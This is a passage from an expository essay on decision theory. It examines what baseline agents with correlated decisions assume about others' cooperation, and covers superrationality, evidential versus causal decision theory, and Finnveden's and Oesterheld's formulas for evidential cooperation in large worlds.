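# If I do not cooperate, will the others? The choice of baseline for agents whose decisions are correlated

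## Background: cooperating with agents who decide as you do

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when the outcome depends on things it does not know, often including what someone else will do. Usually the agent guesses what others will do and picks its best response. But if the agent and another person reason in much the same way, each one's choice is evidence about the other's, even if neither can affect the other. Some philosophers and game theorists think this evidence can be a reason to cooperate, while others think it cannot.

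Suppose Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, and each can pay $1 to give the other $3. (The amounts come from Finnveden's 2023 essay *Asymmetric ECL*.) Neither learns the other's choice before making their own, and Alice knows that Bob thinks a lot like her. Whether she should pay depends partly on what she expects Bob to do if she keeps her dollar. If her keeping it would be a sign that he is keeping his, paying looks attractive. If he will pay anyway, she loses a dollar by paying and gets nothing in return.

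An agent judges cooperating against a *baseline*, which is what it assumes the others will do if it does not cooperate. The usual assumption, called the *all-or-nothing baseline*, is that if the agent does not cooperate, nobody will.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Alice and Bob are playing a prisoner's dilemma. Their net payoffs are:

| | Bob pays | Bob does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice pays** | Alice +$2, Bob +$2 | Alice −$1, Bob +$3 |
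| **Alice does not pay** | Alice +$3, Bob −$1 | Alice $0, Bob $0 |

If Bob pays, Alice gains $3 by keeping her dollar and $2 by paying. If Bob does not pay, she gains $0 by keeping it and loses $1 by paying. Not paying leaves her $1 better off whatever Bob does, so it *strictly dominates* paying. The same is true for Bob. If both players follow this reasoning, they each get $0, when they could have had $2 each by paying.

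Any game with this ordering of payoffs has the same problem. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), the payoffs from highest to lowest are the temptation to defect alone ($3 here), the reward for joint cooperation ($2), the punishment for joint defection ($0), and the payoff of the "sucker" who cooperates alone (−$1). Joint defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player could gain by changing only their own move. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the Rand Corporation, had colleagues play a game like this a hundred times in a row in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story about two prisoners and a prosecutor. Two people who each own the cap the other wants, and must decide separately whether to hand theirs over, face the same dilemma, as does anyone who wants to trade without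 a way to enforce the deal.

### When the other player is a near-copy

Suppose that Bob is an exact copy of Alice, in an identical room, and that both decide deterministically. Each step of the dominance argument still holds. But two of the four outcomes in the table are now impossible, because the copies will do the same thing, so Alice will get either $2 or $0.

Exact copies are an extreme case. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* gradually relaxes the assumption that the players are identical. The other player might have forgotten some childhood memory, be better at basketball, or have received the instructions in a different font. These differences don't affect the reasoning that leads to the decision, so each player's choice remains strong evidence about the other's. Larger differences weaken the evidence but needn't eliminate it.

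Alice and Bob are then *correlated agents*, meaning that each agent's own choice gives them evidence about the other's, even though there is no causal link between the choices. This correlation is in an agent's beliefs and might not appear in a record of past play. Oesterheld points out that if two similar agents always made the same choice, an observer's data would show no correlation, because the choices never vary. The two decisions can still be correlated in Alice's beliefs, because she does not yet know what either will be.

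The strength of the connection has a simple measure, the *perceived influence*, *c*. It is how much more likely Alice thinks Bob is to pay if she pays:

*c* = P(Bob pays, given that Alice pays) − P(Bob pays, given that Alice does not pay).

The word "influence" is a little unfortunate, since nothing travels from one room to the other.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Two theories of rational choice disagree about whether *c* should matter to Alice. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal consequences, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Allan Gibbard and William Harper drew this distinction under its present names in 1978.

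Let *p* be the probability that Bob pays given that Alice pays, and *q* the probability that he pays given that she does not. If Alice is an EDT agent, paying is worth 3*p* − 1 dollars to her and not paying is worth 3*q* dollars. The difference is 3*c* − 1, where *c* = *p* − *q*, so she should pay if *c* is above one third. Finnveden sets *c* at 50 percentage points, which makes paying worth 50 cents more than not paying.

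A CDT agent uses the same probability *b* that Bob pays whether or not she pays, because her act has no effect on him. Paying is worth 3*b* − 1 and not paying is worth 3*b*, so she does a dollar better by keeping her money, whatever *b* is, even though Bob is her twin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperating with a psychological twin as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign that the twin will cooperate but does not cause the twin to do so.

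Philosophers have mostly debated this through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in an opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take a transparent box holding $1,000. Taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, yet people who take only the opaque box tend to end up richer. Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the Prisoners' Dilemma is the same problem, with the other prisoner in the role of the predictor. On his account, the other prisoner is a replica of me, though perhaps a bad one, and what the replica does serves as a prediction of what I do.

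Lewis also worked out how reliable the replica must be for EDT and CDT to disagree. Let *r* be the small prize divided by the large one. The theories disagree when the agent's estimate of the replica's average reliability exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. For prizes of a thousand and a million dollars, this threshold is 0.5005, barely better than chance. In Alice's game, *r* is one third and the threshold is about 0.67. Exceeding this threshold is equivalent to the condition *c* > 1/3, since the average reliability equals (1 + *c*)/2. So the replica does not need to be near-perfect if the large prize is much larger than the small one.

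Lewis thought that one should defect however alike the prisoners are. The other prisoner will cooperate or not regardless of what I do, and either way I do better by defecting. The standard objection is that people who follow this view end up poorer in these situations. Its defenders reply that the situations reward irrationality, so a rational agent can end up with less. In a survey published in 2014, which Oesterheld cites, about 30 percent of professional philosophers favoured taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem, the counterpart of defecting, and about 20 percent favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory leaned especially towards two.

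If a CDT agent learns today that somebody will copy her tonight and make her play against the copies tomorrow, she has a causal reason to commit now to cooperating, because the commitment will affect every copy. Oesterheld notes that this reason doesn't apply to agents who already exist and aren't descended from her. To justify cooperating with them, one has to accept that evidence about another agent's choice is itself a reason.

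The question of the right baseline arises only for people who accept this, because a CDT agent expects the same behavior from the others whether or not she cooperates.

### Superrationality

Hofstadter gave a clear early statement of the all-or-nothing baseline in a June 1983 magazine column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He described writing to twenty friends and asking each for a single letter, C for cooperate or D for defect, to serve as that person's move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator would get $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Everyone would collect $57 in total if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all defected.

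Hofstadter argued that if reason alone determines what to choose, everybody will reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren in different states do when they divide 507 by 13. Only two outcomes are then possible, and everyone gets more if all cooperate (C, $57 each) than if all defect (D, $19 each). Half of his reasoning is "If I choose D, then everyone will choose D." He called thinkers *superrational* if they are rational, count on the others being rational, count on the others counting on it, and so on, and include all this in their calculations.

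Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15. Hofstadter thought some of the cooperators had the wrong reasons. One flipped a coin, and another didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. The most instructive reply came from Scott Buresh, who wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and concluded that about a third of the others would cooperate. He then worked out that with six or seven cooperators, a defector earns roughly three times as much as a cooperator, so he defected. He had used his own inclinations to predict the others' choices, but he treated that prediction as fixed when he made his own choice.

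The all-or-nothing baseline was false for Hofstadter's friends. Six of them cooperated, so anyone who defected believing that everyone else would then defect was wrong about those six. This does not refute a claim about ideal reasoners, since the friends were only bright people answering a puzzling letter.

Oesterheld is more cautious than Hofstadter about how widely the argument applies. He writes that even with such a letter, he would not think of his decision as settling the others' with near certainty. He also describes how information can destroy the correlation. In one of his stories, a postal worker whose predictions are almost perfect tells a player on her way to post a C that eighteen of the nineteen others will defect. Her own choice now gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so her *c* drops to about zero and she loses her evidential reason to cooperate. Oesterheld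 thinks that a player who had committed herself before hearing the prediction could avoid this. On Earth, people usually know a good deal about each other from other sources, which is largely why he looks elsewhere for the argument's real use.

### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

In 2017 Oesterheld proposed *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL), formerly called multiverse-wide superrationality according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview*. The universe is probably vast, perhaps infinite, and most of it is forever beyond our causal reach. If so, it probably contains many agents who reason as we do but want different things, some of whom care about what happens in our part of it. There may be gains from trade with them. Oesterheld imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world with little suffering left. She can either add one more unit to her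 own goal or provide a hundred units to agents elsewhere who also value art, science and happy lives. Somewhere else, an art lover in a very interesting but miserable world has the opposite opportunity. Both do better if both help. They can't talk and nobody can enforce a deal, so they are in what *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) calls a collective prisoner's dilemma. Under EDT, or any other theory that gives weight to correlated choices, each can have a reason to help because helping is evidence that the others help too.

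### The two jobs of a baseline

Oesterheld assumes throughout that the more I cooperate, the more others cooperate. That gives the direction of the correlation, but an agent deciding whether to take part in ECL also needs a view of what happens if it doesn't. The baseline is that view, and it has two roles that are easy to confuse.

The baseline is used both as a belief about the others, which sets the probability *q* that they cooperate even though I do not, and as the zero point from which an agent measures its gain. Finnveden's procedure for finding ECL deals uses one phrase for both. An agent estimates how much more likely the others are to follow the procedure, rather than "naively optimizing for their own values", if it follows the procedure itself. It also checks that it expects to be better off than if it had naively optimised for its own values, though Finnveden adds in a footnote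 that this may not be the relevant comparison.

Even Alice's simple game shows that the jobs are different. Suppose she thinks Bob has a 50 percent chance of paying if she pays and no chance if she doesn't. Paying is then worth $0.50 to her, and not paying is worth nothing. If the chances are instead 90 percent and 40 percent, paying is worth $1.70 and not paying is worth $1.20. In both cases, her perceived influence is 50 percentage points and her reason to pay is the extra $0.50 she expects from paying. But if we measure her gain from the outcome where nobody pays, cooperating earns her $1.70 in the second case, even though she could have expected $1.20 of that without paying.

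The mistake does not change the decision whether to pay here, since both ways of counting favour paying. But it matters when the parties have to settle how much each should contribute, because a fair share of the gains depends on the baseline from which the gains are measured. Bargaining theorists call the payoffs the parties receive without an agreement the *disagreement point*. Treutlein observes that nobody bargains in ECL, so it is unclear what the non-compromise outcome should be.

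A harder problem arises when an agent does not want the others to cooperate. Finnveden raised it in an appendix, as a difficulty for his own procedure. If the others' cooperation is treated as a single event worth *g* to the agent, and the agent gives up *l* by cooperating, then cooperating is worthwhile when *c* × *g* is greater than *l*. For Alice, *g* is $3 and *l* is $1. But if the others' cooperation with one another harms a third party, whom Finnveden calls *k*, then *g* is negative for *k*, and no positive value of *c* can satisfy the inequality. A stronger correlation makes cooperating worse for *k*, because *k*'s cooperation is then stronger evidence that the harmful cooperation happens.

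So *k* cannot use "if I do not cooperate, the others won't" as a reason to cooperate. Finnveden writes that "k would love for others to not cooperate", so if *k* believed the all-or-nothing baseline, it would stay out. The belief is also doubtful, since the parties who gain from each other's help have good reason to cooperate without *k*. That suggests an *exclusion baseline*: if I stay out, the others cooperate among themselves. An agent who believes this would not protect itself by abstaining. It might still join if joining were evidence that the others would treat it better, but Finnveden did not know whether *k* could reasonably believe that.

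## Why the assumption works between two parties

With only two parties, the all-or-nothing baseline is the assumption that if I do not cooperate, the other party will not either. The earliest arguments for this assumption appealed to symmetry and did not use probabilities.

### The symmetry argument

In *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, Collins (2022) describes two prisoners, Andrea and Bryan, in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. Hofstadter's reasoning applies here too. Bryan is as rational as Andrea, so he will reach whatever answer she does. The only possible outcomes are then one year each or five years each, so Andrea should stay silent.

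Anatol Rapoport may have been the first to argue this way, according to *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015), and Hofstadter came to the idea independently. Lawrence Davis defended another version in 1977 and 1985. *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995) responds to Davis's version.

The standard reply from game theory, which Ken Binmore set out at length, is that the argument works only if two of the four outcomes are excluded. The rules of the game allow all four, so Andrea can confess while Bryan stays silent. The restriction therefore has to come from facts about how the two reason. Such facts exist if they are exact copies, but if we know only that both are rational, we also need to assume that reason favours exactly one answer and that both prisoners will find it.

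A weaker form of the argument does not require certainty that the two choices will match. Let *m* be the probability that they do. Andrea can expect 5*m* years if she confesses and *m* + 10(1 − *m*) = 10 − 9*m* years if she stays silent. Silence gives the shorter expected sentence when *m* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

Collins rejects both forms. Suppose Andrea has settled on silence and expects Bryan to be silent too. She could save herself a year by switching, and that wouldn't make Bryan switch. Collins concludes that her plan is unstable. He also thinks the 71 percent figure rests on a mistake, because it treats one prisoner's decision as conditional on the other's when the two decisions are separate events.

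### Two readings of "if I defect, he defects"

The objection depends on how we read "If Andrea confesses, Bryan confesses." It can be a prediction that someone who learns she confessed should expect that he did too. It can also be a claim about what would happen if she changed her choice. On the causal reading of that claim, we imagine her choosing differently, change whatever her choice causes, and keep everything else the same. Her choice does not affect Bryan's, so his stays as it was.

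This is why Lewis could say that he would defect even if he were certain that the other prisoner would decide as he did. Suppose both prisoners stay silent, so their choices match as expected. Even so, on the causal reading, Andrea would have gone free if she had confessed.

Andrea also can't use common rationality to predict what Bryan would do if she chose wrongly. Suppose the rational choice is to stay silent. If she confesses, she is not being rational, so the assumption that both prisoners are rational is false. But that assumption was her only reason to expect Bryan to match her.

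Similarity supports the assumption better than shared rationality does. If Andrea and Bryan share habits of thought, including bad ones, then her confessing is a sign that he confesses too, whether or not confessing is rational. Lewis notes in a footnote that Davis's partners are alike because both are rational, but that partners can also be alike because they are prone to the same irrationality. Oesterheld also argues mostly from similar decision-making. He considers that argument more rigorous, and it applies even when the players are not known to be rational.

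### The evidential reply

A defender of EDT can agree with everything Lewis says about causes. She claims only that Bryan probably confesses *given that* Andrea does, and two events can be causally separate and still carry information about each other. Hofstadter's two schoolchildren have no effect on each other's long division, but one child's answer is good evidence of the other's. So Collins is right that the prisoners' decisions are separate events, but that doesn't make them statistically independent.

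The objection about instability has a similar answer. When Andrea considers switching from silence to confession, under EDT she must consider what to expect of Bryan if she switches. If he thinks as she does, he has probably switched too. She can expect to save the extra year only if her beliefs about Bryan are already settled before she chooses. If they are, *c* is close to zero and EDT also recommends confessing.

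The remaining disagreement is about which conditional should guide a choice. Leslie (1991) disagreed with Lewis on this. He imagines that he has a perfect double in another half of the universe. If he throws a stone at a bird, his double throws one as well, so he can get a bird killed there by throwing a stone here. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing". He concedes that it isn't true causation, but he thinks it is just as good for guaranteeing that things get done. His case depends on that guarantee, which only a perfect double can provide. With a less exact replica, throwing the stone just makes the other throw more likely, and the agent has to ask how much more likely.

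Critics of EDT have a well-known counterexample. Oesterheld uses Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, in which people who chew gum are much more likely to die of throat abscesses. It turns out that a gene causes both the abscesses and the chewing, and that gum actually protects the throat. These are the death rates:

| | Has the gene | Lacks the gene |
|---|---|---|
| **Chews gum** | 89% | 8% |
| **Does not chew** | 99% | 11% |

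Everyone does better by chewing. But chewing is a sign of having the gene, so it seems that an agent who acts on correlations must refuse the gum. Most people find this refusal absurd, and a causal decision theorist will say that cooperating with a twin is the same mistake.

Oesterheld doubts that EDT leads to refusing the gum. The people in the study presumably chewed because they felt like it, and the gene works by making people feel like it. Someone who refuses gum because she has read the study and applied EDT learns nothing about her genes from refusing. Likewise, if you know that a sprinkler has watered the lawn, wet grass is no evidence of rain.

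### The functional reply

*Functional decision theory* offers a different answer, in which an agent treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure and asks what would follow if that procedure had a different output everywhere it runs. If Bryan and Andrea use the same procedure, supposing a different output changes both their choices. A functional decision theorist therefore rejects the step in the objection that holds Bryan's choice fixed. On this view, the counterfactual "if I defected, he would defect" is true, even though neither prisoner's choice causes the other's.

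This approach also treats the twin case differently from the gum case. The gene isn't an instance of Andrea's decision procedure, so it stays fixed when she imagines choosing differently, and she chews. Oesterheld calls the connection between twins logical, because my cooperating implies that every other implementation of my algorithm cooperates. The theories he lists as recommending both cooperating with the twin and chewing the gum include Wolfgang Spohn's variant of causal decision theory and Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a close relative of the functional theory.

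The two replies support the baseline to different degrees. EDT gives an answer for any amount of resemblance, because *c* can be 0.5 or 0.05. The functional reply is clearest when both parties run the same procedure. If Bryan's procedure is only somewhat like Andrea's, it is hard to say whether changing the output of hers should change the output of his. Oesterheld doesn't commit to either theory and suspects there is no simple general account of how different agents' decisions correlate.

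### When only the change in probability matters

Finnveden's calculations use *c*. In the game where Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $3, she expects to be $0.50 better off by paying if she perceives her influence on Bob as 0.5. She doesn't need to know how likely Bob is to pay if she keeps her dollar. The 0.5 is assumed, and influence between real agents may be far weaker.

This convenience comes from the payoffs. *What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?* works out when it holds. Suppose Alice thinks there is a probability α that Bob's choice is bound to match hers, and that otherwise he cooperates with probability Γ whatever she does. Bob then cooperates with probability α + (1 − α)Γ if she cooperates and (1 − α)Γ if she doesn't. The difference, α, is her perceived influence.

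In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Alice should cooperate if α is above 1/3, whatever the value of Γ. If the lone defector gets 5 instead of 4, the threshold becomes (Γ + 1)/(Γ + 3), which rises from 1/3 to 1/2 as Γ goes from 0 to 1.

In the version with 4, cooperating always lowers Alice's payoff by 1 and Bob's cooperation always raises it by 3, so her payoff is the sum of one amount that depends on her act and another that depends on his. In the version with 5, cooperating lowers her payoff by 2 if Bob cooperates and by 1 if he defects. To know what she is giving up, she has to know which he is more likely to do. The same is true of Andrea and Bryan's prison terms, since confessing shortens Andrea's by one year if Bryan is silent and by five if he confesses.

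Oesterheld thinks that payoffs usually do add up this way between agents in distant parts of the universe, because their acts don't interact. There are exceptions. For example, someone who wants at least one proof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist somewhere gets nothing from a second proof.

So when two parties have additive payoffs, the all-or-nothing baseline can be false without making the decision worse, as long as each party has the right value for *c*.

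### What counts as the same choice

Alice and Bob had the same two options, which made it obvious which of his acts corresponded to which of hers. Most parties are not so well matched. Oesterheld illustrates this with three players who can send each other cake but can't communicate:

| | Starts with | Tastes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | Likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry |
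| **Player 2** | 3 vanilla | Likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla |
| **Player 3** | 1 strawberry | Likes both equally |

All three would be better off if player 1 ended up with one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 with one strawberry, and player 3 with two vanilla. But infinitely many other divisions would also make everyone better off. And if player 1 sends player 2 a strawberry cake, it isn't clear whether this is evidence that player 2 will send back vanilla, or how much.

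An agent's reasons are a better guide to what a similar agent will do than its outward behaviour is. Suppose Anna hurts her right arm and bandages it with her left hand, and a few days later Bob hurts his left arm. People expect Bob to bandage his left arm, even though Anna bandaged her right, because her reason was to stop the bleeding. Oesterheld's general rule is that if you do something only for a particular reason, your doing it gives you no evidence about agents who don't know or care about that reason.

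He therefore looks for a standard that all the parties could adopt for the same reason. Each would maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities in its own part of the universe, but the weights are hard to choose. Giving every utility function a weight of one doesn't work, because utilities have no natural unit, and multiplying one party's numbers by a hundred would give that party a hundred times the influence. Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 avoids that, but some parties may then do worse than with no compromise at all. A millionaire who counts a beggar's preferences equally with her own gives up half her resources and gets little back. Oesterheld adds that if you accept a scale because it favours you, your acceptance is little evidence of what the parties it hurts will do.

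Oesterheld's own criterion is that everyone should expect the same gain from the compromise, which again requires a baseline for measuring the gain. He first considers the difference between a full compromise and none, which amounts to the all-or-nothing baseline, but doubts that this is the right comparison. One alternative is to compare what a party expects if it cooperates with what it expects if it defects, using whatever conditional its decision theory provides. Another is an exclusion baseline, which keeps everyone else in the compromise and removes only the party in question, along with the weight on its utility. Oesterheld leaves the choice of baseline open.

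There may not even be weights that produce equal gains. In the cake example, maximising a weighted sum gives all the strawberry cake to whichever player adds the most to the sum per cake, and likewise all the vanilla. With two flavours and three players, someone gets no cake unless two players tie, in which case the sum doesn't determine who gets what.

The size of a party's gain can also depend on when it is measured. In another of Oesterheld's examples, two agents will each receive two buttons for a cake machine, and each can press only one. One button sends cake to the agent who presses it, and the other sends 20 percent more cake to the other agent. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 the reverse, but they don't yet know which flavour the machine makes. If both flavours are equally likely, both agents do well to agree that whoever likes the flavour more should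 get all the cake. If the machine then turns out to make vanilla, agent 1 gets nothing by keeping to the agreement, when he could have had some cake by ignoring it. Oesterheld thinks the agents should commit before they find out the flavour, so a party can have reason to accept a fair compromise that later leaves it worse off.

### Finnveden's procedure

Finnveden also considers correlation between ways of deciding, instead of between acts. In this procedure, Alice looks for a joint policy, which assigns an action to every party. She must expect the policy to serve her values better than simply pursuing them would, given how much more likely the others are to follow this procedure if she does. Each of the others must expect the same for their own values, by their own estimates of their influence. The policy should also be easy for everyone to settle on independently, for instance because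 it divides the gains fairly and no party could do better without another doing worse.

The parties may do very different things, but they share the decision to follow the procedure. Finnveden thinks this decision could be strongly correlated because the argument for it doesn't depend on anyone's particular circumstances.

With two parties, his conditions reduce to a short formula. Suppose the policy has Alice give up *l*<sub>A</sub> so that Bob gains *g*<sub>B</sub>. It has Bob give up *k* × *l*<sub>B</sub> so that Alice gains *k* × *g*<sub>A</sub>, where *k* is a positive number that sets the size of Bob's contribution. Let *c*<sub>AB</sub> be Alice's perceived influence on Bob and *c*<sub>BA</sub> his on her. Both gain from the policy if

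*c*<sub>AB</sub> × *k* × *g*<sub>A</sub> > *l*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>BA</sub> × *g*<sub>B</sub> > *k* × *l*<sub>B</sub>.

Alice's condition sets a minimum for *k*, namely *l*<sub>A</sub> / (*c*<sub>AB</sub> × *g*<sub>A</sub>), and Bob's sets a maximum, (*c*<sub>BA</sub> × *g*<sub>B</sub>) / *l*<sub>B</sub>. A deal exists if the minimum is below the maximum, which is the same as

*c*<sub>AB</sub> × *c*<sub>BA</sub> × (*g*<sub>B</sub> / *l*<sub>A</sub>) × (*g*<sub>A</sub> / *l*<sub>B</sub>) > 1.

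Finnveden calls *g*<sub>B</sub> / *l*<sub>A</sub> Alice's *leverage* at helping Bob, which is how much he gains for each unit she gives up. For a deal to exist, the product of both influences and both leverages has to exceed 1. This product divides each party's gain by that party's own loss, so nobody has to compare Alice's utility with Bob's.

Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, while Bob can send Alice any amount at a one-to-one rate. Each has a perceived influence of 0.5 on the other. Multiplying the two influences by the two exchange rates gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25, which is more than 1, so there are deals that both would accept. Alice needs Bob to send more than $2, because she counts only half of what he sends. Bob will send at most $2.50, half of the $5 he stands to receive. Finnveden suggests $2.33, which gives Alice 0.5 × $2.33 − $1 and Bob 0.5 × $5 − $2.33, or about $0.17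 each.

That splits equally what each expects to gain by following the procedure, but it doesn't split the money equally. If both follow through, Alice ends up $1.33 ahead and Bob $2.67 ahead. To make those amounts equal, Bob would have to send $3, and he would refuse because he expects only $2.50 in return. If they were certain to match each other's choices, both would accept $3. So the strength of the correlation affects both whether there is a deal and what terms are possible.

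Finnveden lists several gaps in the procedure. The argument is easiest to make when the parties know each other's beliefs, and he isn't sure it holds when they are all guessing. He also isn't sure that a rough attempt at the procedure is good evidence about agents who use a much more sophisticated version. Finally, the procedure considers only two options for each party, following it or naively pursuing its own values, when a party might find another way of cooperating that suits it better.

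### Many agents on each side

ECL involves many agents with each set of values, and this changes how much an agent gives up by cooperating. Finnveden imagines that Alice cares only about paperclips and Bob only about staples. Alice can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1. Where Bob lives, both cost $6. Alice can make six staples for every paperclip she gives up, so her leverage is 6, and Bob's is 1. If each has a perceived influence of 0.1 on the other, the product of their influences and leverages is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, which is far too low for a deal.

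Now suppose there are huge numbers of paperclip maximisers in Alice's position and of staple maximisers in Bob's. If Alice follows the procedure, each of the other paperclip maximisers is 20 percentage points more likely to follow it too. That is bad for her, because they will make staples instead of the paperclips she wants. Almost all of her loss from cooperating now comes from the paperclips they don't make, rather than the ones she doesn't make herself.

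Write *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> for the numbers of agents on each side, and *c*<sub>AA</sub> and *c*<sub>BB</sub> for their perceived influence on others who share their values. The two conditions become

*n*<sub>B</sub> × *c*<sub>AB</sub> × *g*<sub>A</sub> > *n*<sub>A</sub> × *c*<sub>AA</sub> × *l*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>A</sub> × *c*<sub>BA</sub> × *g*<sub>B</sub> > *n*<sub>B</sub> × *c*<sub>BB</sub> × *l*<sub>B</sub>.

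If either side can adjust its contribution, the same reasoning as before shows that a deal exists when

(*c*<sub>AB</sub> × *c*<sub>BA</sub>) / (*c*<sub>AA</sub> × *c*<sub>BB</sub>) × (*g*<sub>B</sub> / *l*<sub>A</sub>) × (*g*<sub>A</sub> / *l*<sub>B</sub>) > 1.

With the numbers above, this is (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.2) × 6 × 1 = 1.5, so a trade is now possible.

With a million agents on each side, Alice can expect about 200,000 more paperclip maximisers and about 100,000 more staple maximisers to cooperate if she does. Each of those paperclip maximisers gives up one paperclip to make six staples. If each of the staple maximisers makes 2.5 paperclips instead of 2.5 staples, Alice expects to gain 250,000 paperclips and lose 200,000. A staple maximiser who cooperates expects to gain 600,000 staples and lose 500,000. Any rate between two and three paperclips for six staples would satisfy both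 sides.

The deal works because Alice's loss from cooperating has shrunk. When she was alone, her choice settled with certainty whether she took that loss, as if her influence on her own side were 1. Now that influence is 0.2, only twice her influence on the other side. The number of partners she has makes no difference, because the numbers of agents cancel out of the formula. If there were ten times as many paperclip maximisers, each staple maximiser would just have to contribute ten times as much.

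Weak correlations therefore needn't prevent a deal in a large enough world. If all four influences were ten times smaller, the result would still be 1.5, because it depends on how much influence an agent has on those with other values relative to its influence on those who share its own. Finnveden expects that agents will usually have more influence on those who resemble them, though he hasn't proved it. That would make the fraction of influences smaller than 1, so the leverages would have to be large enough to compensate.

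Oesterheld had calculated a simpler case in which all the agents are perfectly correlated, and found that an agent should give its own values no priority and help others whenever it can do more good for them than for itself. Finnveden's formula gives the same result if influence across the two sides equals influence within them. If influence across the sides is half as strong as influence within them, as in the paperclip example, and the two sides have equal leverage, each should help the other only when this does more than twice as much good as helping itself.

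These formulas assume that everyone on a side is in the same position and that both sides know all the numbers. The numbers of agents cancel out, but they could still cause a problem, because an agent might take its own existence as evidence that agents like itself are common. If both sides do this, they will disagree about how many agents are on each side, and so about what a fair contribution is.

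### Misdescribing one's own rule

These formulas use an agent's influence on whether others follow *the same* procedure, so the agent has to know which procedure it is really following. Lukas Gloor thinks this is easy to get wrong, and discusses it in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a post on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). MSR, short for multiverse-wide superrationality, is the older name for ECL.

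Gloor expects people to use *cooperation heuristics* rather than calculate an ideal compromise. Examples are helping other cooperators' values a good deal when this requires little sacrifice, and not harming them for a small gain. But the parties differ in how common their values are, how easy those values are to promote, how well others understand them, and what they would have to give up. Any of these differences can affect which heuristic a party finds attractive. Gloor calls it "superrationalizing" when you think you are following one heuristic but are actually following another.

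He invents two value systems to show how this happens. Straightforwardists want things that most other cooperators also want, while Complicatedists care little for the popular projects. The Straightforwardists tell themselves that a crude rule is good enough, and that everyone should just look for projects that benefit many value systems. The Complicatedists worry about being left out, so they take special care that no value system gets hurt and put their effort into Supercomplicatedism, which is even rarer than their own. Each group expects the other to reason as it does.

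Both are wrong, because each group has a reason for its approach that doesn't apply to the other. The Straightforwardists are content with crude reasoning because it happens to suit them, while the Complicatedists are careful because their own values are at risk. Oesterheld gives a blunter example, in which a player called Dennis might hope to settle what is rational for everyone by adopting the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players have no reason to care about Dennis. If his thinking is evidence of anything, it is that a player called Dana is making an exception for Dana.

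Generous agents can make the same mistake. In another of Gloor's cases, the Complicatedists work on a popular project that does nothing for them, trusting that agents elsewhere will be just as conscientious and will notice opportunities to help Complicatedists. But they haven't themselves looked for opportunities to help rare value systems. If even they settle for the most obvious project, they have little reason to expect better from people who benefit from it.

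In Finnveden's terms, an agent who misdescribes its rule puts too high a number into the formula. Even a small error can make a deal look good to both parties when it is bad for at least one of them. In the $5 example, the product is 1.25 if both influences are 0.5, but 0.8 if both are 0.4. Gloor tentatively concludes in the CLR post that it is safer to work on projects that both one's own values and others' support than to trade favours based on comparative advantage. He admits that the total gains would be smaller, and that this is bad news for those whose values have little in common with anyone else's.

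### What each party has to want

All of these examples assume that each party wants the other to cooperate. Finnveden's formula gives the wrong answer without this assumption. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to destroy $5 of the other's money, and each has a perceived influence of 0.5. Each one's "gain" from the other's act is now −$5. The minus signs cancel, so the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−5) × (−5) = 6.25, which is well above 1. But each would expect to lose 0.5 × $5 + $1 = $3.50 by going through with it. The formula came from comparing a minimum contribution with a maximum one, and that comparison makes sense only if both gains are positive.

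When both gains are positive, the assumption "if I do not cooperate, the other will not either" gives Alice a reason to cooperate, because by staying out she would lose what Bob would have provided. Bob has the same reason. Alice also does not have to worry about cooperation continuing without her. If she stays out, Bob has nobody left to cooperate with, and if he cooperates anyway, he only sends her money, which does not harm her.

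## When two parties' cooperation harms a third

Two people can cooperate at somebody else's expense. Suppose that whenever Alice or Bob pays $1 to give the other $3, a bystander loses $1. Alice and Bob have the same reasons to pay as before, because the bystander's loss doesn't affect their payoffs. Oesterheld gives a grimmer example, in which twenty sadists play a donation game whose payoffs are hours spent torturing a slave. If their decisions are correlated strongly enough, each sadist does best by cooperating, which increases the total amount of torture. His point is that decision theory is about achieving goals, whatever they are.

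The victims in that example have no decision to make. The all-or-nothing baseline has problems when the person who loses is also an agent with something to offer, whose choice might be correlated with the others'. Finnveden shows this with a three-player game.

### The three-button game

Call the players i, j and k. (In the two-party formula *k* was a multiplier, but here k is a player.) Each has one button:

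- i's button takes $1 each from i and k, and gives j $3.
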